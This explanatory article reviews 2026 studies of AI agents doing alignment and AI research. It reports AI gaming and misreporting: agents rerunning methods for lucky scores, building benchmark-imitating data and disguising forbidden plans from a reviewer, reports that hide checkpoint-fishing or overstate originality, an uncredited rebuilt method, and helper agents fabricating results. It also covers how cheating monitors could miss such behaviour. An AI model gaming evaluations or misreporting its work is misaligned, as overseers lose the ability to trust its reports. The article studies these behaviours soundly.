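For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. An auditing tool called Petri also tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversations with the models, and the trained models did better in nearly all of these audits. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and hadn't just trained them to pass the tests. Using several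 benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that the agents developed on only one did not generalise.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw a score for each. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Some of those ideas might have worked after a few hours of adjustment. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison.

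Picking the best of 150 results also makes the winning method look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good, and random error in each score had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would on average be about five points too high. An error of that size wouldn't matter much for deception, where the agents closed 82% of the gap, but it could matter when two methods have similar scores.

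### A weaker model trains a stronger one

To align its successors, AI will have to train models more capable than itself. The August study included an early test of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but couldn't change the training method.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. By comparison, one stage of training for the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of examples. Sonnet 5's best set closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

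The cheap method scored nearly as well as the expensive one, but on the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to score well on. Sonnet 5 saw its score after every attempt, so it could tailor its method to the audit, whereas Anthropic's own training has to cover many things that the audit doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers would normally want to run. And Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus, the model it was training, with a score of 156 to Opus's 158 on an index of general capability. People trying to align a superhuman AI would face a far larger gap.

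### The rate of suspected cheating

After the main experiments, a monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one category). None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

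The low rate of detected cheating is encouraging, but the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, though later models might not. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could have missed anything that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

### Do agents keep to known human ideas?

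The agents mostly used familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique of training a model on its own answers from cases where it didn't give in to the user. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard approach. The agents also improved on existing methods. On sycophancy, for instance, some adjusted the model's internal state to reduce flattery while it wrote the training examples, which made the examples cleaner.

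This is roughly how these agents would behave if they kept the habits of a text predictor. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found something similar in four attempts to have AI agents write a machine-learning paper without help. Three failed, and one recurring problem was a bias towards the defaults in the models' training data. The April agents also clustered around a few ideas when nobody gave them different starting points.

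But the August study's setup encouraged familiar methods. Its agents began by reading a survey of published research, and they had to cite at least five works in every proposal. A half-hour limit on training also left little room for elaborate methods. When the researchers removed the survey in a sycophancy run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was only one run, but it suggests that the agents followed the literature partly because it helped. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents also switched from their first choice to a different form of training when it scored better.

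The tendency toward unoriginal ideas seems less peculiar to AI when the agents are compared with people. An AI judge rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human researchers' ideas at 36 and 41. When the researchers had the judge reject unoriginal proposals, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In the Petri audits, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

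So the agents could move away from standard methods when something pushed them to. The experiments don't show whether they usually prefer those methods because of the text they learned from, the survey they read, or because the methods work. Researchers could test this by comparing how varied the proposals are from agents with and without a survey, on problems where the usual method is known to fail. An AI judge's novelty ratings may also be unreliable, since it could give a high rating to an unusual combination of known techniques that contains no new principle.

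### A new training method as the target

Epoch AI, a research group, tested how AI agents perform when reusing a known method doesn't solve the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique and compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning may give a program with one small fault the same score of zero as one that is wrong throughout, even though the computer often prints an error message explaining what happened. In the new method, the model acts as its own teacher and uses these messages to produce a far more detailed training signal.

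GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying earlier techniques it had access to. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after allowing for gains from lucky reruns and for the fact that Sol's method made training slower. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

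Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Both reports also overstated how original the methods were. Almost nothing had worked, but a reader would have had to check the records to find that out.

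By the time Epoch AI published its results, newer models had come out that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with it.

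This test was hard and had only one target. Epoch AI chose an idea that had succeeded, though researchers also try many that fail. Most human researchers given the same problem and a few weeks would probably not have matched it either.

### When the original authors judged the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no single score for success. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of an unpublished paper. One paper was about the characters that a language model can adopt and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then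 reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading AI conference.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. They found the data poorly chosen and the writing very hard to follow. In the second project, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap".

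The agents started well. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, and they handled hundreds of hours of computing without trouble. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and ended up with their weakest ideas. The agent working on characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent ever started over, and both left more than half of their money for running the model unspent.

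The agents also had plenty of warning from AI reviewers, which read draft after draft. The reviewer built into the agents' setup never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms included many that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. These results therefore don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it.

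Unlike the agents in the other studies, these mostly reported their failures honestly. They began with more marketable claims but withdrew them when the evidence was against them. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case.

The study covered only two projects, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study's design. The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same problems, so these probably weren't specific to one model or setup.

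### Why the results differ

The August study and the two rejected papers used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't explain why the study went so much better.

| Study | What the agents had to do | What their work had to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, weak-to-strong training | Raise one score | Four existing methods, tuned by two people | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| July, unpublished papers | Answer an open question | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |
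| August, ten failures | Raise several benchmark scores | Ideas that people had no chance to test | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
| October, unseen training method | Raise a score by inventing a technique | A successful new human method | 15% of the human gain for one model, none for the other |

Feedback explains part of the difference. The agents in August learned within about an hour how good a method was, and could try again about 150 times. The agents in July got written criticism, which they had to interpret, and could only guess how to address it. Carlsmith had earlier made much the same distinction between research that can be measured with a number and research that people have to judge.

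But the October agents also had a score, and they still failed. The standard of comparison mattered more in that study. Epoch AI gave no credit for lucky reruns and little for borrowed techniques, and it compared the agents with a method already known to work. If the August study had required a new kind of training method, most of its 1,601 proposals would have been disqualified. The August agents did well because some published technique usually worked once they had adapted it.

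People had also done an important part of the work before the August agents began, by deciding what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running alignment experiments, working out what alignment should aim for, and making particular systems more aligned. He puts benchmark design in the second group, although researchers usually treat it as part of experimental work and it is often the hardest part. Both Anthropic studies automated the first and third kinds of work and left the second to people.

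Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. They also note that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. An agent that needs a week to find out whether a method worked can't try 150 methods in two days, so alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where results come sooner.

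### Newer models

More recent evidence is mostly about tasks with a clear measure of success. In a pilot study, METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked people to make a training program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the April study, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). In both groups, people worked alongside the AI throughout.

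In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The July result may therefore soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.
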